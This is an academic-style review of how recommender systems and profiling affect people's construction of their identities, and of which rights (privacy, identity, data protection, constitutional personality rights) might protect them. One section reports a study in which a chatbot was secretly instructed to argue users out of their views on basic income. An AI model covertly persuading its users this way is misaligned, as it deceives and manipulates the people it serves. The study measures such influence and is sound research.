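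*Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self* gives a different reason to doubt Brown's optimism. It compares digital platforms with earlier media through which people came to know themselves, and finds that platforms leave out self-reflection. Someone who keeps a diary has to think about herself to write it, but a recommender system can build a detailed profile of Hao without any reflection on his part. He reflected only because he happened to notice a pattern, and most users presumably keep scrolling without reflecting.

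### Did somebody hide the influence?

The lawyer's parents could have pressed her openly, so Frankfurt's test doesn't depend on how an influence works. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) instead classify influences by their method. Persuasion, in their sense, appeals openly to a person's power to decide, with arguments or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though the person still knows what is happening and can explain afterwards why she gave in. Manipulation influences her decision in a hidden way, so that she doesn't fully understand why she acted as she did.

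Susser and colleagues illustrate manipulation with a woman who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her without manipulating her, because she can see what they are doing. If other friends know she worries about her weight and secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, they do manipulate her, even if she stays sober and agrees that she should. Susser and colleagues therefore think manipulation harms a person's autonomy, her capacity to make her own choices for her own reasons, whether or not it leaves her worse off.

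For Susser and colleagues, manipulation requires that the influencer intend to hide the influence. Exploiting a weakness and targeting a particular person are the usual means but aren't required, although the shorter *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) includes both in its definition of online manipulation. Proving that someone was manipulated would require knowing what both the influencer and the target were thinking, so Susser and colleagues propose judging practices by whether a reasonable person would expect them to manipulate. Their clearest example comes from a Facebook document that an Australian newspaper obtained in 2017, which described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or like a failure. Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people on this basis. Susser and colleagues would consider such targeting undoubtedly manipulative.

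Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that "hidden" is too difficult to define. He asks, for example, whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on well-founded assumptions instead. Anyone can see that health officials want to put smokers off by informing and disgusting them. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings so that people would drink instead, the influence would have been hidden in the sense that matters.

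Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and give the example of a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that if someone knows a friend is playing on her guilt, either she can't resist, and the friend has coerced her, or she can resist, and has given in for a bad reason. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) describes manipulation in its subtitle as "sometimes hidden, always careless". Roughly, a careless influencer wants a method that works and doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons. This seems a better description of many recommender systems. Their designers are rarely plotting against anyone, but a system that maximises viewing time will recommend whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have good reasons to watch.

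### Hidden influence in an experiment

People tend to fear hidden influence because they think it is powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this belief in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and gave people four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

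The secret arguments moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who would back a payment of 1,500 dollars a month. The open conversation shifted this share by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. The secret campaign shifted it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

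The secret campaign had little effect partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of the group never came across the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. A typical mention ran to 54 words, against 212 in the open conversation. But even for the people the secret arguments reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.

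The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. However, they also asked people about basic income every week and found no clear effect of the secret campaign at any point. The campaign was not perfectly hidden, since people in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it.

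Susser and colleagues could accept all of this. On their account, the practice is wrong even when it fails, just as it is wrong to lie to someone who sees through the lie. But the identity-construction conception is about constraints, and the practice constrains almost nobody if it rarely works. The open conversation, which Susser and colleagues would class as persuasion, influenced people a great deal. Its defenders can say that people ought to change their minds when they hear good arguments and know that someone is trying to persuade them. That defence is reasonable for a single conversation, but less convincing if a company can afford a persuasive conversation with every user every day.

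The experiment also provides little evidence about feeds, because the chatbot had to wait for users to bring up money or work, while a recommender system chooses the subject. The X users whose political views shifted over seven weeks had seen material the system selected every time they opened the app. Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and tested it on a single issue. They note that a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade.

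In Hao's and Farah's cases, nobody tried to hide anything. The company wanted them to stay on the site, the system used whatever predicted that they would, and both know that software chooses their posts. So by the definition in *Online Manipulation*, nobody manipulated Farah, although she probably suffers the most harm. In Ines's case, if an advertiser conceals the retouching and plays on teenagers' insecurity, the practice is manipulative even though it isn't aimed at her in particular. A label saying "retouched" would remove this objection, but Ines might still dislike her nose.

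### Are there enough options left?

On the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, a person can lack autonomy even if no one has wronged them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he wrote that the ideal behind personal autonomy is that "people should make their own lives", and he called an autonomous person only "part author" of his life. Raz thought that autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He illustrated the need for options with two examples. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough to eat but can't climb out, so he can decide only such things as whether to sleep now or later. A woman shares a small island with a dangerous animal that hunts her, so all her decisions are about how to survive. Neither can do much to shape their own life, even though many of the woman's choices are important.

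Raz thinks the variety of our options matters more than their number, so a choice among a hundred identical houses offers less than a choice between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. This fits our intuitions about parents rather well. Violin lessons take up a girl's Saturdays but leave open most of the lives she could lead, whereas keeping her out of school closes off a great many of them.

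A feed can restrict choice even if it closes off nothing. A boy whose bookshop shows him only fantasy novels can still borrow poetry from a library, but an option is of little use to someone who has never heard of it, and a feed with 200 nearly identical posts is like Raz's street of identical houses. Raz was concerned with the options in a whole life, however, and a single app seldom supplies all of them. A listener whose music app plays 90 per cent jazz still hears other music in shops, in films and at weddings. The test becomes more demanding if a few ranking systems, all relying on similar predictions, choose most of what someone reads, watches and hears.

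Hao's feed gives him an option he had nearly forgotten. Farah can still be a Muslim in many ways and can ring her relatives whenever she likes. Ines has the strongest case for an unreasonable constraint, because she can't avoid billboards or her classmates. If every admired face around her has the same nose, she can feel at ease with fewer ways of looking, though she could still care about many other things.

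### Can she still shape her own life story?

Raz counts the options a person has at a given time. Baruh and Popescu, in *Temporal selves under siege*, are more interested in how she develops over time. They propose treating privacy as a "right to becoming", which protects people's capacity to form themselves and to act on their own values. They understand autonomy as relational, meaning that people learn to make choices through other people and within a particular culture. On this view, the daughter who owes her Welsh and her violin to her parents is no less autonomous for it. They combine this with a narrative view of identity, on which people understand themselves by connecting their past, their present and their hopes for the future into one story.

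Baruh and Popescu borrow a scheme from the sociologists Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische, in which people draw on past experience to make sense of a new situation, judge between their present options, and imagine possible futures. They see a risk that software will interfere with each. Systems that choose which memories to show someone can change how she sees her past. Feeds can draw her attention towards passing impulses and away from her long-term goals. Predictions about her can direct her towards some futures and limit others, especially at vulnerable moments of change.

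Suppose a woman gives up nursing after a bad year. Her phone keeps showing her photographs from that year, and a job site keeps recommending hospital work because of her record. She can still retrain as a carpenter, and nobody has hidden anything from her. But she may find it harder to think of herself as anything except a failed nurse, and the earlier tests would barely detect that effect.

One objection comes from the British philosopher Galen Strawson, who denied in "Against Narrativity" (2004) that people all experience their lives as stories, or that they should. Baruh and Popescu could give up the story and keep the rest, since even someone who lives from day to day has to remember, judge and plan. A harder objection for them to answer is that their right covers far too much. Families also influence identity when they choose which photographs to frame, or when a grandmother tells the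 same embarrassing story every Christmas. Baruh and Popescu can reply that the granddaughter can argue with her grandmother, who may eventually change her mind, but can't argue with the job site. This difference is only one of degree, however, and they don't say how much interference is too much. They also offer no evidence on how often software has such effects. Their account is therefore better at explaining why an influence harms someone than at identifying which influences are harmful.

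On this account Farah has a real grievance. She has accepted a false explanation of her own past behaviour and has lost some of the relationships that shaped her as a result. Hao's new account of himself connects an attraction he has felt since his youth with a future he wants, so the feed has probably helped him, although he too may have misread it. Ines probably has a grievance as well, because she is still forming a view of herself and constant comparison with faces that don't exist makes that harder.

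### Does she keep the abilities that a democracy needs?

Rouvroy gives no test for the word "unreasonable", but her argument suggests that an influence becomes unreasonable when it weakens people's abilities to resist social pressure to conform and to take part in public deliberation. She denies that there can be a right to autonomy, because autonomy is a capability that people have to varying degrees, and a state can no more provide it than it can provide musical talent. A fundamental right to autonomy would also require parents to justify every restriction they place on a child. The law can instead protect some of the conditions in which people develop autonomy, and she regards privacy and data protection as the closest legal substitutes for such a right. Which abilities need protecting depends on the society and the period, and she names these two for our own time.

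Rouvroy thinks that profiling can unreasonably constrain identity because it changes the people it describes. She cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people change in response to how experts classify them, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Rouvroy was writing in 2008 about ambient intelligence, a plan for homes, streets and shops full of sensors that would adapt to each person without her having to ask. She feared that such surroundings would set standards of normal behaviour and reward people for meeting them. If the system always shaped a person's desires before she was aware of them, she would have no independent basis for contesting it. Rouvroy thinks privacy gives people room to think differently from the majority and to revise their own preferences. For example, a man who is losing his faith can read about atheism for a year before he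 says anything to his family.

On Rouvroy's approach, privacy is valuable mostly for what it contributes to society, which invites an objection. A democracy could probably survive well if software steered everyone's taste in music and holidays, and a hermit who never votes seems to have as strong a claim to his identity as a member of parliament. Rouvroy has two answers. The first is that her case doesn't rest only on democracy, since she also describes privacy as a precondition for human dignity. The second is that the abilities she has in mind are general, so someone who has never questioned her taste in music or her choice of career may well find it harder to question a government. That is plausible, but it is a guess. The nearest evidence is the fall in views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after the Snowden leaks, which concerned state surveillance.

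The difference between Hao and Farah matters less on Rouvroy's approach than on Brown's. Hao's feed encourages him towards a life that some people around him may disapprove of, and Rouvroy wants privacy to protect the freedom to live that way. But the feed does this through a classification that he can't see or contest, and the same is true for Farah. Rouvroy would object to that even when it turns out well. Ines's case is a very clear example of pressure to conform, although disliking her nose does not obviously make her a worse citizen.

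### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows whether each test would count the influence as an unreasonable constraint.

| Test | Hao | Farah | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | No | No, unless she must also understand herself, as Brown requires | Only if she disowns the wish for a different nose |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, because nobody meant to hide anything | Yes, if someone concealed the retouching |
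| Adequate options (Raz) | No, he has gained one | No | Only if the ideal is almost everywhere |
| Life story (Baruh and Popescu) | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Democratic abilities (Rouvroy) | Yes, if he cannot contest the classification | Yes, for the same reason | Only if it weakens her ability to resist pressure |

If an influence had to fail all five tests to count as unreasonable, almost none would, and Farah's feed would be considered reasonable. If failing one test were enough, Hao's feed would count as unreasonable even though it seems to have done him good. So would much ordinary parenting, because small children can't contest anything and parents hide quite a lot from them.

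Agre's definition requires both a constraint and that it be unreasonable, so the tests combine better if some are used for the first condition and the rest for the second. Raz's options and Baruh and Popescu's life story help to establish whether there is a constraint, meaning that the influence seriously narrows what a person can become or misleads her about who she is. The other three bear on whether the constraint is unreasonable. It is if the person would reject it on learning how it works, or if somebody keeps her from finding out or answering back. Rouvroy's emphasis on abilities also supplies an exception for parents, who may decide a great deal for a child who can't yet object, as long as they bring her up to be able to question their decisions later.

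On this combined test, Hao has no complaint, because his feed has widened his life. Farah has one, because her feed has misled her about herself and the site gives her no way to find out. A line telling her that she sees these posts because of where she lives would largely resolve it. Ines has a complaint if the ideal seriously affects her and people have concealed the retouching, but thousands of photographers and friends share the responsibility, and no single picture matters much. The secret campaign for or against basic income used an unreasonable method, but it hardly constrained most people.

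The combined test works for judging how a company designs a service, but much less well for judging what has happened to one person. Velez and colleagues could estimate a small effect only by comparing thousands of randomly assigned people, and nobody can compare Farah with the woman she would have been without her feed. It therefore makes sense to judge practices by their expected effects on users in general, as Susser and colleagues do with manipulation. People will still disagree about how much narrowing is serious, as they do about religious schools. But an inspector could at least check whether the company tells Farah why its site shows her what it does.

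## Is this a matter of privacy, or of a separate right to identity?

Farah's complaint about her misleading feed is reasonable, but it may not be about privacy. The site revealed no secret and may have used only her address. Some critics think privacy loses its meaning if it covers cases like hers, and some would give her a separate right to identity. Others doubt that any individual right would help much, because the site judged her by what other people do.

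### Does privacy turn into liberty?

The breadth objection is older than recommender systems. Solove (2002), in *Conceptualizing Privacy*, reviewed theories on which privacy protects "personhood", the attributes that make people who they are. Agre's definition is similar, as is the view of the philosopher Stanley Benn, who thought that people who know they are being watched begin to see themselves as objects with a fixed character and limited possibilities. Hildebrandt's worry about overdetermination is much the same, except that it concerns a profile rather than a watcher.

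Solove, an American legal scholar, objects that these theories are vague, because their defenders seldom explain what personhood is, and too broad, because what is most personal need not be private. A painter, for example, may express her deepest self in a picture and then hang it in a public gallery. Solove also cites Gavison's point that having to beg to survive is an affront to a person's dignity but not a loss of privacy. Agre's definition seems open to the same objection. A law that bars women from universities is clearly an unreasonable constraint on the construction of their identities, yet few people would say that it violates their privacy.

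American lawyers have argued about this for decades. From 1965 the Supreme Court relied on a right to privacy to protect decisions about contraception and later abortion, though it withdrew the protection for abortion in 2022. The political philosopher Michael Sandel complained that the Court had confused privacy with autonomy. The philosopher Judith DeCew replied that the concepts can overlap, so one law may violate both. She also argued that people can lose privacy even when nobody learns anything new about them, for example when they have to listen to propaganda or when subliminal advertising manipulates them.

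The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argued instead that a state that protects whatever is central to people's identities has to decide what is central, and so imposes its own view on them. He defined privacy as the freedom not to have the state determine one's life too completely. Solove answers that hardly anything would violate privacy under this definition, because people often lose privacy through many small encroachments. A feed would constrain someone in the same way, since no single post matters much. Solove adds that the state has to be involved, because people would have little security in which to define themselves without laws against assault, trespass and the collection of personal information.

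The best reply to the breadth objection is to accept it and narrow the conception, as Zuiderveen Borgesius does with retouched photographs and as Koops and Galič do by requiring a link with the boundaries of a person's own sphere. The law on universities then no longer falls under privacy, and Farah's case becomes doubtful. A site that knows only her address has hardly crossed a boundary, and a pizza shop that puts leaflets through doors uses the same information. Narrowing the conception makes privacy less vague, but it may leave Farah with a real complaint that has no name.

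### A right not to be misrepresented

In *Oblivion*, the legal scholar Gomes de Andrade proposes the name "right to identity". He has also criticised Agre's definition for stretching privacy too far and leaving too little to identity. In his view, the two can conflict. For example, an adopted woman may be able to learn who gave birth to her only if her birth mother loses some privacy.

He relies on two distinctions. The first is between substantive rights, which protect interests that people and societies consider important, and procedural rights, which set the rules for protecting those interests. He considers data protection procedural. When a man asks a company for a copy of his file, the right to see it is a means of protecting something else, which may be his privacy, his identity or his freedom of religion.

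Privacy and identity are both substantive rights, and Gomes de Andrade separates them by whether the information is true, a criterion he calls alethic, from the Greek word for truth. Someone violates a man's privacy only by learning or revealing true private facts about him without permission, but violates his identity by representing him in a way that doesn't fit who he takes himself to be. Crediting him with merits he lacks also misrepresents him. An old newspaper article about a man's bankruptcy may be accurate in every detail and still give a wrong picture of him twenty years later. The article doesn't violate his privacy, because the facts were public from the start, so Gomes de Andrade bases the right to have such material deleted on identity. The right to identity protects a person's interest in being different from their past self as well as from other people.

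Italian courts developed a separate right to identity in the 1970s to protect people from having someone else's idea of their identity imposed on them. Konder describes how lawyers have since extended it to the process of constructing an identity. Gomes de Andrade wanted European data protection law to mention this right explicitly. When he wrote, the 1995 Data Protection Directive singled out privacy among the rights it was meant to protect, although profiling can also harm people through wrong guesses about them.

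Target's predictions show why it makes sense to mention both privacy and identity. If Target sends coupons for baby clothes to 1,000 women who each have a 40 per cent chance of being pregnant, it has correctly guessed a private fact about roughly 400 of them and misrepresented roughly 600. On the alethic criterion, the pregnant women can complain about privacy and the others about identity, though Target treated them all alike and can't tell them apart. If a woman had to choose the correct right to invoke, she would have to disclose whether she was pregnant.

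The criterion works less well for the newsreader whom a website correctly labelled a conservative. The site neither revealed a private fact about her nor misrepresented her. She objects that it narrowed what she might become. Gomes de Andrade (2012), in *The right to personal identity in the information age*, defines the right more widely, to include having several identities online and deleting and recreating oneself. This definition comes closer to covering her complaint, but the breadth objection then applies to the right to identity too.

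### De Hert's draft article

In *A right to identity to face the Internet of Things?*, the Belgian legal scholar De Hert (2008) drafted a sentence that could be added to a human rights treaty. States would undertake to respect everyone's right to "preserve and develop his or her ipse and idem identity without unlawful interference". He modelled it on the article in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child that protects a child's identity, including nationality, name and family relations.

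De Hert wrote the paper for UNESCO when people expected networked everyday objects to record much of what they did. He feared that machines would sort people into profiles they couldn't see, and that people would behave "normally" to avoid a bad one. He also feared that their sense of self would suffer, because people learn who they are partly by comparing how they see themselves with how others see them, and they can't do that with a profile nobody shows them.

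De Hert thinks privacy is poorly suited to protecting identity. Lawyers usually understand privacy as protection against intrusion, but people also need others to act to support their identity. He cites a UNICEF estimate from 2000 that 50 million babies, or 41 per cent of births worldwide, went unregistered. An unregistered child may be unable to prove her age or nationality, even though no one has intruded on her. Other identity disputes, such as those over family names, have little to do with privacy because surnames are so public.

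De Hert also thought privacy was at a political disadvantage because many people regard it as a selfish, liberal value. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni concluded in almost every case study in *The Limits of Privacy* that privacy should give way to public health or safety. De Hert expected identity claims to meet the same prejudice once people classed them as privacy claims. He thought this had already happened to anonymity, whose connection with free speech was no longer discussed.

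De Hert had doubts about his own proposal. Names, nationality, sexual identity and medical implants each call for a different balance of interests, and a vague general right wouldn't determine that balance. Such a right might also strengthen claims made on behalf of races, religions and nations, and so constrain the people who belong to them. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objects when others expect him, as a black gay man, to organise his life around his race or sexuality. De Hert would oppose a right to identity that encouraged such expectations, and he mentions a code of ethics or several narrower rights as alternatives. He and Gomes de Andrade returned to the idea in *Proposing a right to identity within the international framework of human rights* (2013).

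His draft is weaker than his argument. He insists that identity needs support as well as protection, but he asks states only to "respect" it. He also writes "unlawful" where Agre writes "unreasonable", so a company whose profiles complied with existing law would not violate the right, even if those profiles left people little room to construct their identities.

### Data protection without privacy

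Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, also want privacy to cover less, but they don't propose identity as a replacement. They argue that the right to privacy becomes "overburdened and stretched" when people use it against systemic problems, such as inequality and the power of those who hold data about millions of others. In their account, the right to privacy emerged in the nineteenth century to protect against intrusion, and data protection arose almost a century later to govern automated records.

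They would treat data protection as infrastructure regulation, like the rules for public utilities. A water inspector tests the supply without waiting for someone to prove that it made them ill. Independent regulators would check how institutions handle data, with help from the public, and rely less on individuals to refuse or complain.

Yang and Yan give examples of how confusing data protection with privacy causes harm. Chinese courts have dismissed many data protection cases because the data were not private, or because claimants couldn't prove fault and causation, as a privacy claim requires. Some national courts in Europe declined to apply data protection rules where the processing didn't clearly infringe privacy. Researchers in the FIDIS network also saw an advantage in a separate data protection regime, since lawyers only have to establish whether someone is processing personal data,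 without settling the difficult question of whether something is a privacy issue.

This account differs from that of Gomes de Andrade, who thinks data protection represents no value of its own. Yang and Yan warn that, on that view, people will dismiss data protection as paperwork. They count fairness, accountability and the prevention of collective harm among its aims.

They make a strong case about enforcement but a weaker one about purpose. An inspector examining Farah's feed has to know what counts as harm, just as a water inspector has to know which bacteria are dangerous. An unreasonable constraint on identity is one candidate. The overload objection also assumes that privacy is a shield around a private zone, which Agre's definition does not. It may therefore be an objection to the word "privacy" more than to the idea. Yang and Yan cite research that the Western concept of privacy is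 foreign to many Asian societies, and that in Thailand the main justification for privacy is saving face. Face concerns how one appears to others, which is fairly close to what Gomes de Andrade wants a right to identity to protect.

### Other people's data

Individual rights of any kind offer limited protection here because a profile rests mostly on data about other people. Suppose that half of Target's 1,000 earlier customers had withdrawn their data, and that pregnant customers were as likely to withdraw as the rest. Target would still have 200 pregnant customers out of 500 and would still give the next customer a 40 per cent chance of being pregnant. The earlier customers can't protect her by guarding their own privacy, and she can protect herself only by shopping elsewhere or hiding her purchases. The FIDIS researchers also noted, when the old Directive was in force, that companies can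 build group profiles from anonymous data, in which case the people concerned may have no right to prevent it.

The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen developed a theory from such cases in "A Relational Theory of Data Governance" (2021). She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the horizontal relations between people who resemble one another in the data. Companies collect data about one person largely to act on others like her, but rights over one's own data mostly concern the vertical relation. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of the horizontal relations are just, which she considers the main question.

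Another response is to extend privacy to groups. In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, the philosopher Floridi points out that the debate has focused on individuals. He compares people to sardines, because fishers cast their nets to catch the shoal, not any one fish. A report for the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, warns that groups collectively suffer manipulation, stigmatisation and discrimination through profiling.

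But someone has to exercise a group's right on its behalf. If an association of conservative Muslim women had a right over how systems portray its members, it could object to a demeaning stereotype, but it could do nothing for Farah, who complains that she got the group's posts at all. In other cases, the members don't know that they form a group, as when a music app treats listeners alike because they all skip songs after twenty seconds. Viljoen's approach avoids this difficulty because a public body can decide which inferences are acceptable without finding a representative for every group.

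Defenders of the identity-construction conception can accept most of this. They already hold, with Mead and Cohen, that people form their identities through others. The problem in Farah's case is that a system may have used her neighbours to suggest who she is. But if an insurer uses a group profile to raise prices for a whole district, the residents may feel no different about themselves, and their complaint is about fairness rather than identity.

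### The case for overlap

Koops and Galič give the strongest reply to those who would take identity out of privacy. They examined six well-known definitions of privacy and argued that each largely matches their own, which defines privacy in terms of spaces where people can be themselves. Westin, for example, valued control over information partly because people need moments "off stage" when they can lay their masks aside.

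Another of the six comes from Jeffery Johnson, who defined privacy as freedom from others' judgement in matters that a culture places beyond judgement. In his example, a scholar asks her colleagues to recommend a cheap murder mystery. They may judge her taste in novels, but they interfere with her privacy if they use it to judge her scholarship. Koops and Galič connect this with identity because people see themselves partly through the eyes of those who might judge them. Profiling can do the same on a large scale as the colleagues would, by carrying a judgement from one part of a person's life into another.

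Koops and Galič conclude that such definitions emphasise different aspects of the same thing, and that each may suit a different problem. A Council of Europe text on profiling supports their view, stating that privacy and data protection entail separate spheres of life in which each person can control how she uses her identity. *Identity, Profiles and Pseudonyms in the Digital Environment* instead defines identity in terms of privacy, proposing that information amounts to an "identity" when it can interfere with someone's privacy and data protection rights.

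Koops and Galič admit that they simplified some definitions, that all six came from American literature, and that they may have found identity and space because they were looking for them. Privacy and identity can also overlap even though some cases involve only one of them. An unregistered birth is a problem of identity but not of privacy, and a peeping Tom whom nobody ever notices violates privacy without affecting how anyone sees himself. The argument is therefore a reply to those who think that identity has no place in privacy, but Gomes de Andrade can accept it, since he thinks both rights derive from dignity and self-determination.

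### Contextual integrity and the newsreader

One of the six definitions, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, includes a procedure for judging cases. She holds that people experience a violation of privacy when information about them flows in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where they shared it. She calls respect for these norms contextual integrity. A woman who tells her priest in confession that she is depressed, for instance, doesn't expect him to alert her children or her doctor. To analyse a practice, one identifies who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms it is passed on. One then compares these with the settled norms and considers the purposes the setting serves.

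Suppose the newsreader's label is accurate and she has accepted a clear notice. She is both the subject and the sender, the website is the recipient, and the information is her reading history. She shared it on the understanding that the site would use it to choose her news, so the flow seems proper. If the website sold the label to a recruitment agency, it would move information from her private reading into the job market, which would clearly be a violation under Nissenbaum's procedure. The identity-construction conception also counts against the sale, because the agency would get an image of her that she hadn't chosen to project. But only that conception applies directly to the narrowing of her feed, which needs no further flow of information.

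A follower of Nissenbaum could object to the feed by appealing to the purpose of news, which is partly to acquaint citizens with views other than their own. A site that uses someone's reading history to hide those views works against that purpose. This argument works well for news but doesn't extend easily to Ana's music app, because few people think listeners need a balance of jazz and folk. However, Nissenbaum can rely on norms people already recognise, whereas defenders of Agre still have to work out what "unreasonable" means.

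### What turns on the label

The label affects who can complain, against whom, and what they can get. Details differ between countries, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Complaint | Who brings it | Against whom | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The person whose private life someone has intruded on or exposed | Traditionally the state, and in many countries private parties too | An order to stop, or compensation |
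| Identity | The person whom someone has misrepresented | Whoever publishes or uses the false image | Correction or deletion |
| Data protection | The person whose data someone processes, or a regulator | The organisation responsible for the processing | Access, correction, deletion or a fine |
| Group relations | A public body or an association | Companies and agencies that draw the inferences | Rules on which inferences they may draw |

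Farah would have a weak case under a narrow right to privacy, since the site may know only where she lives. The right to identity that Gomes de Andrade defines in *Oblivion* fits better, but he is mostly concerned with how others present a person to the public, and the site showed the misleading image only to her. De Hert's version, which also covers ipse identity, would fit best, but no treaty contains it.

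Data protection is therefore probably Farah's most practical route. Her address is personal data, so she needn't first establish that the case concerns privacy or identity. But Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that data protection law currently fails to protect people against risky inferences. A woman whose district a company has profiled from anonymous records is worse off than Farah, because the company may hold no data about her that she could ask to see or correct. She would depend on a regulator with the power to examine the profile itself.

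## How far do constitutions and human rights courts protect self-development?

A parliament can weaken data protection law or underfund the regulator that people like Farah depend on. Constitutions and human rights treaties are harder to change, and courts have found in some of them a right to develop one's own personality. Courts have mostly enforced this right against governments, usually in cases about matters such as surnames, which have little to do with recommender systems.

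### The German census judgment

Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, gives everyone the right to the free development of their personality, within the limits set by other people's rights and the constitutional order. The constitutional court reads it together with Article 1(1), on human dignity, to derive a general right of personality. The court has never drawn up a closed list of what this right covers, so it can extend the right to new threats.

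It did so in a case about the census planned for 1983. The census law required everyone to give their main source of income, religious membership, means of transport to work and commuting time, and anyone who refused could be fined. The law also let officials use the answers to correct the registers of residents, and pass individual records without names to ministries and municipalities.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) begins with the fact that computers let officials keep details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with other records into a partial or almost complete "personality profile", which the person could not properly check. The judges reasoned that people who can't tell what others know about them find it hard to make their own plans and decisions. People who worry that officials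 may record and keep any unconventional behaviour will try not to attract attention, and someone who expects the authorities to note who attends a demonstration may stay at home. This harms the individual and also democracy, which needs citizens who take part. The judges concluded that people have a right to informational self-determination, which is the authority, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data.

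The reasoning resembles Agre's definition, which came fourteen years later, because it concerns what people feel free to do and become. But the right is a right to control data, like Westin's, and doesn't cover everything the reasoning might. The argument also depends on people being worried. It fits the Wikipedia readers who avoided articles on terrorism after the Snowden leaks much better than it fits Ana, who doesn't know that her music app has settled on jazz and so has no reason to restrain herself.

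The judges also set limits on the right. They wrote that information about a person reflects her dealings with others, so it doesn't belong to her alone. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest if a clear and proportionate law allows it. When officials demand data about identifiable people, the law must state the purposes precisely, and officials may collect only what those purposes require. The judges added that no item of data is trivial any longer, since its importance depends on what someone can combine it with.

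The Federal Constitutional Court treated statistics more leniently, because nobody can foresee every use of a census. Statisticians may collect data for many purposes if they keep the answers secret and anonymize them as soon as possible. The court upheld the census questions, subject to extra safeguards. It struck down the comparison with the registers and the transfers to ministries and municipalities, but allowed transfers for research. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) found that the rules for the 2011 census also respected the right.

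### From collecting data to analysing it

The census judgment covered only data that the state demands from citizens. Later cases dealt with police use of data that had already been collected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched the records of universities and other bodies for men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim, had studied, and came from certain countries. A Moroccan student complained, and in 2006 the constitutional court held that the police may search in this way only if there is a concrete danger to something as important as people's lives. A general fear of terrorism is not enough. The court also considered that such a search could stigmatise Muslims. Each fact about the student was ordinary, and he objected to the reference class in which the police had placed him.

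In February 2023 the same court held that laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowing police to use software that links separate databases were unconstitutional. Hesse was using a system built by the American company Palantir. The judges treated automated analysis as an interference in its own right, because software can produce new knowledge about a person from records the police already hold, and may come close to a full profile. The more a system can do, the more serious the threat must be before the police may use it. The judges saw particular risks in self-learning systems, whose conclusions people may be unable to trace.

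This is much closer to how companies profile people. If an inference can interfere with a person's rights even when the data was collected lawfully, a woman who willingly gave a shop her purchase history could still object to what the shop inferred from it. However, both rulings concern the police, who can arrest people based on a wrong inference.

### Private life under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights has no article on the development of personality. Article 8 protects "private and family life", the home and correspondence, and allows governments to interfere only by law and only where necessary for aims such as public safety or the rights of others. The law professor Jill Marshall notes in *Personal Identity Rights Development and Recent Adoption Cases* that identity rights are not in the text. The European Court of Human Rights developed them by interpreting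 Article 8.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024), the article gives people a sphere in which to pursue "the development and fulfilment of their personality", which includes forming relationships with others. The court also uses personal autonomy as a principle for interpreting the article. In *Mikulić v. Croatia* (2002), it found that Croatia had failed to respect a child's private life because its courts took so long over a paternity case that she was left uncertain who her father was. The state had failed to help her learn something about who she was, though no official had intruded on her.

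Zuiderveen Borgesius adopts a distinction from Serge Gutwirth and De Hert that helps explain why this case is unusual. In his account, the right to privacy is an "opacity tool" because it lets people stay hidden, and data protection is a "transparency tool" because it permits most processing but makes organisations do it openly and fairly. The child in Croatia wanted recognition instead, as do most people who bring cases about their identity.

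Article 8 doesn't protect everything people care about. The European Court of Human Rights has held that it doesn't cover hunting with hounds, and the former European Commission of Human Rights, which screened the court's cases, said the same of keeping a dog. A claim within the article's scope can still fail. Haircuts, beards and clothing express a person's personality, but the court accepted a university's ban on beards and France's ban on veils that cover the face in public. It ruled against an absolute ban on beards in a Lithuanian prison, however, because the government had shown no pressing need for it.

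Judges decide many of these cases by applying two doctrines. The first is a threshold of severity, below which a complaint doesn't count as a failure to respect private life. The second is the margin of appreciation, the latitude that judges leave to governments. The margin is narrow where an important part of someone's identity is at stake, and wider where European countries disagree or a government has to balance competing interests. These considerations can conflict, since countries disagree about many things that matter to people's identities. *The Interrelation of Private and Political Autonomy under the ECHR* (2026) criticises the habit of treating identity as a purely individual interest that competes with democracy. The German census judges had avoided this by arguing that democracy itself depends on self-determination.

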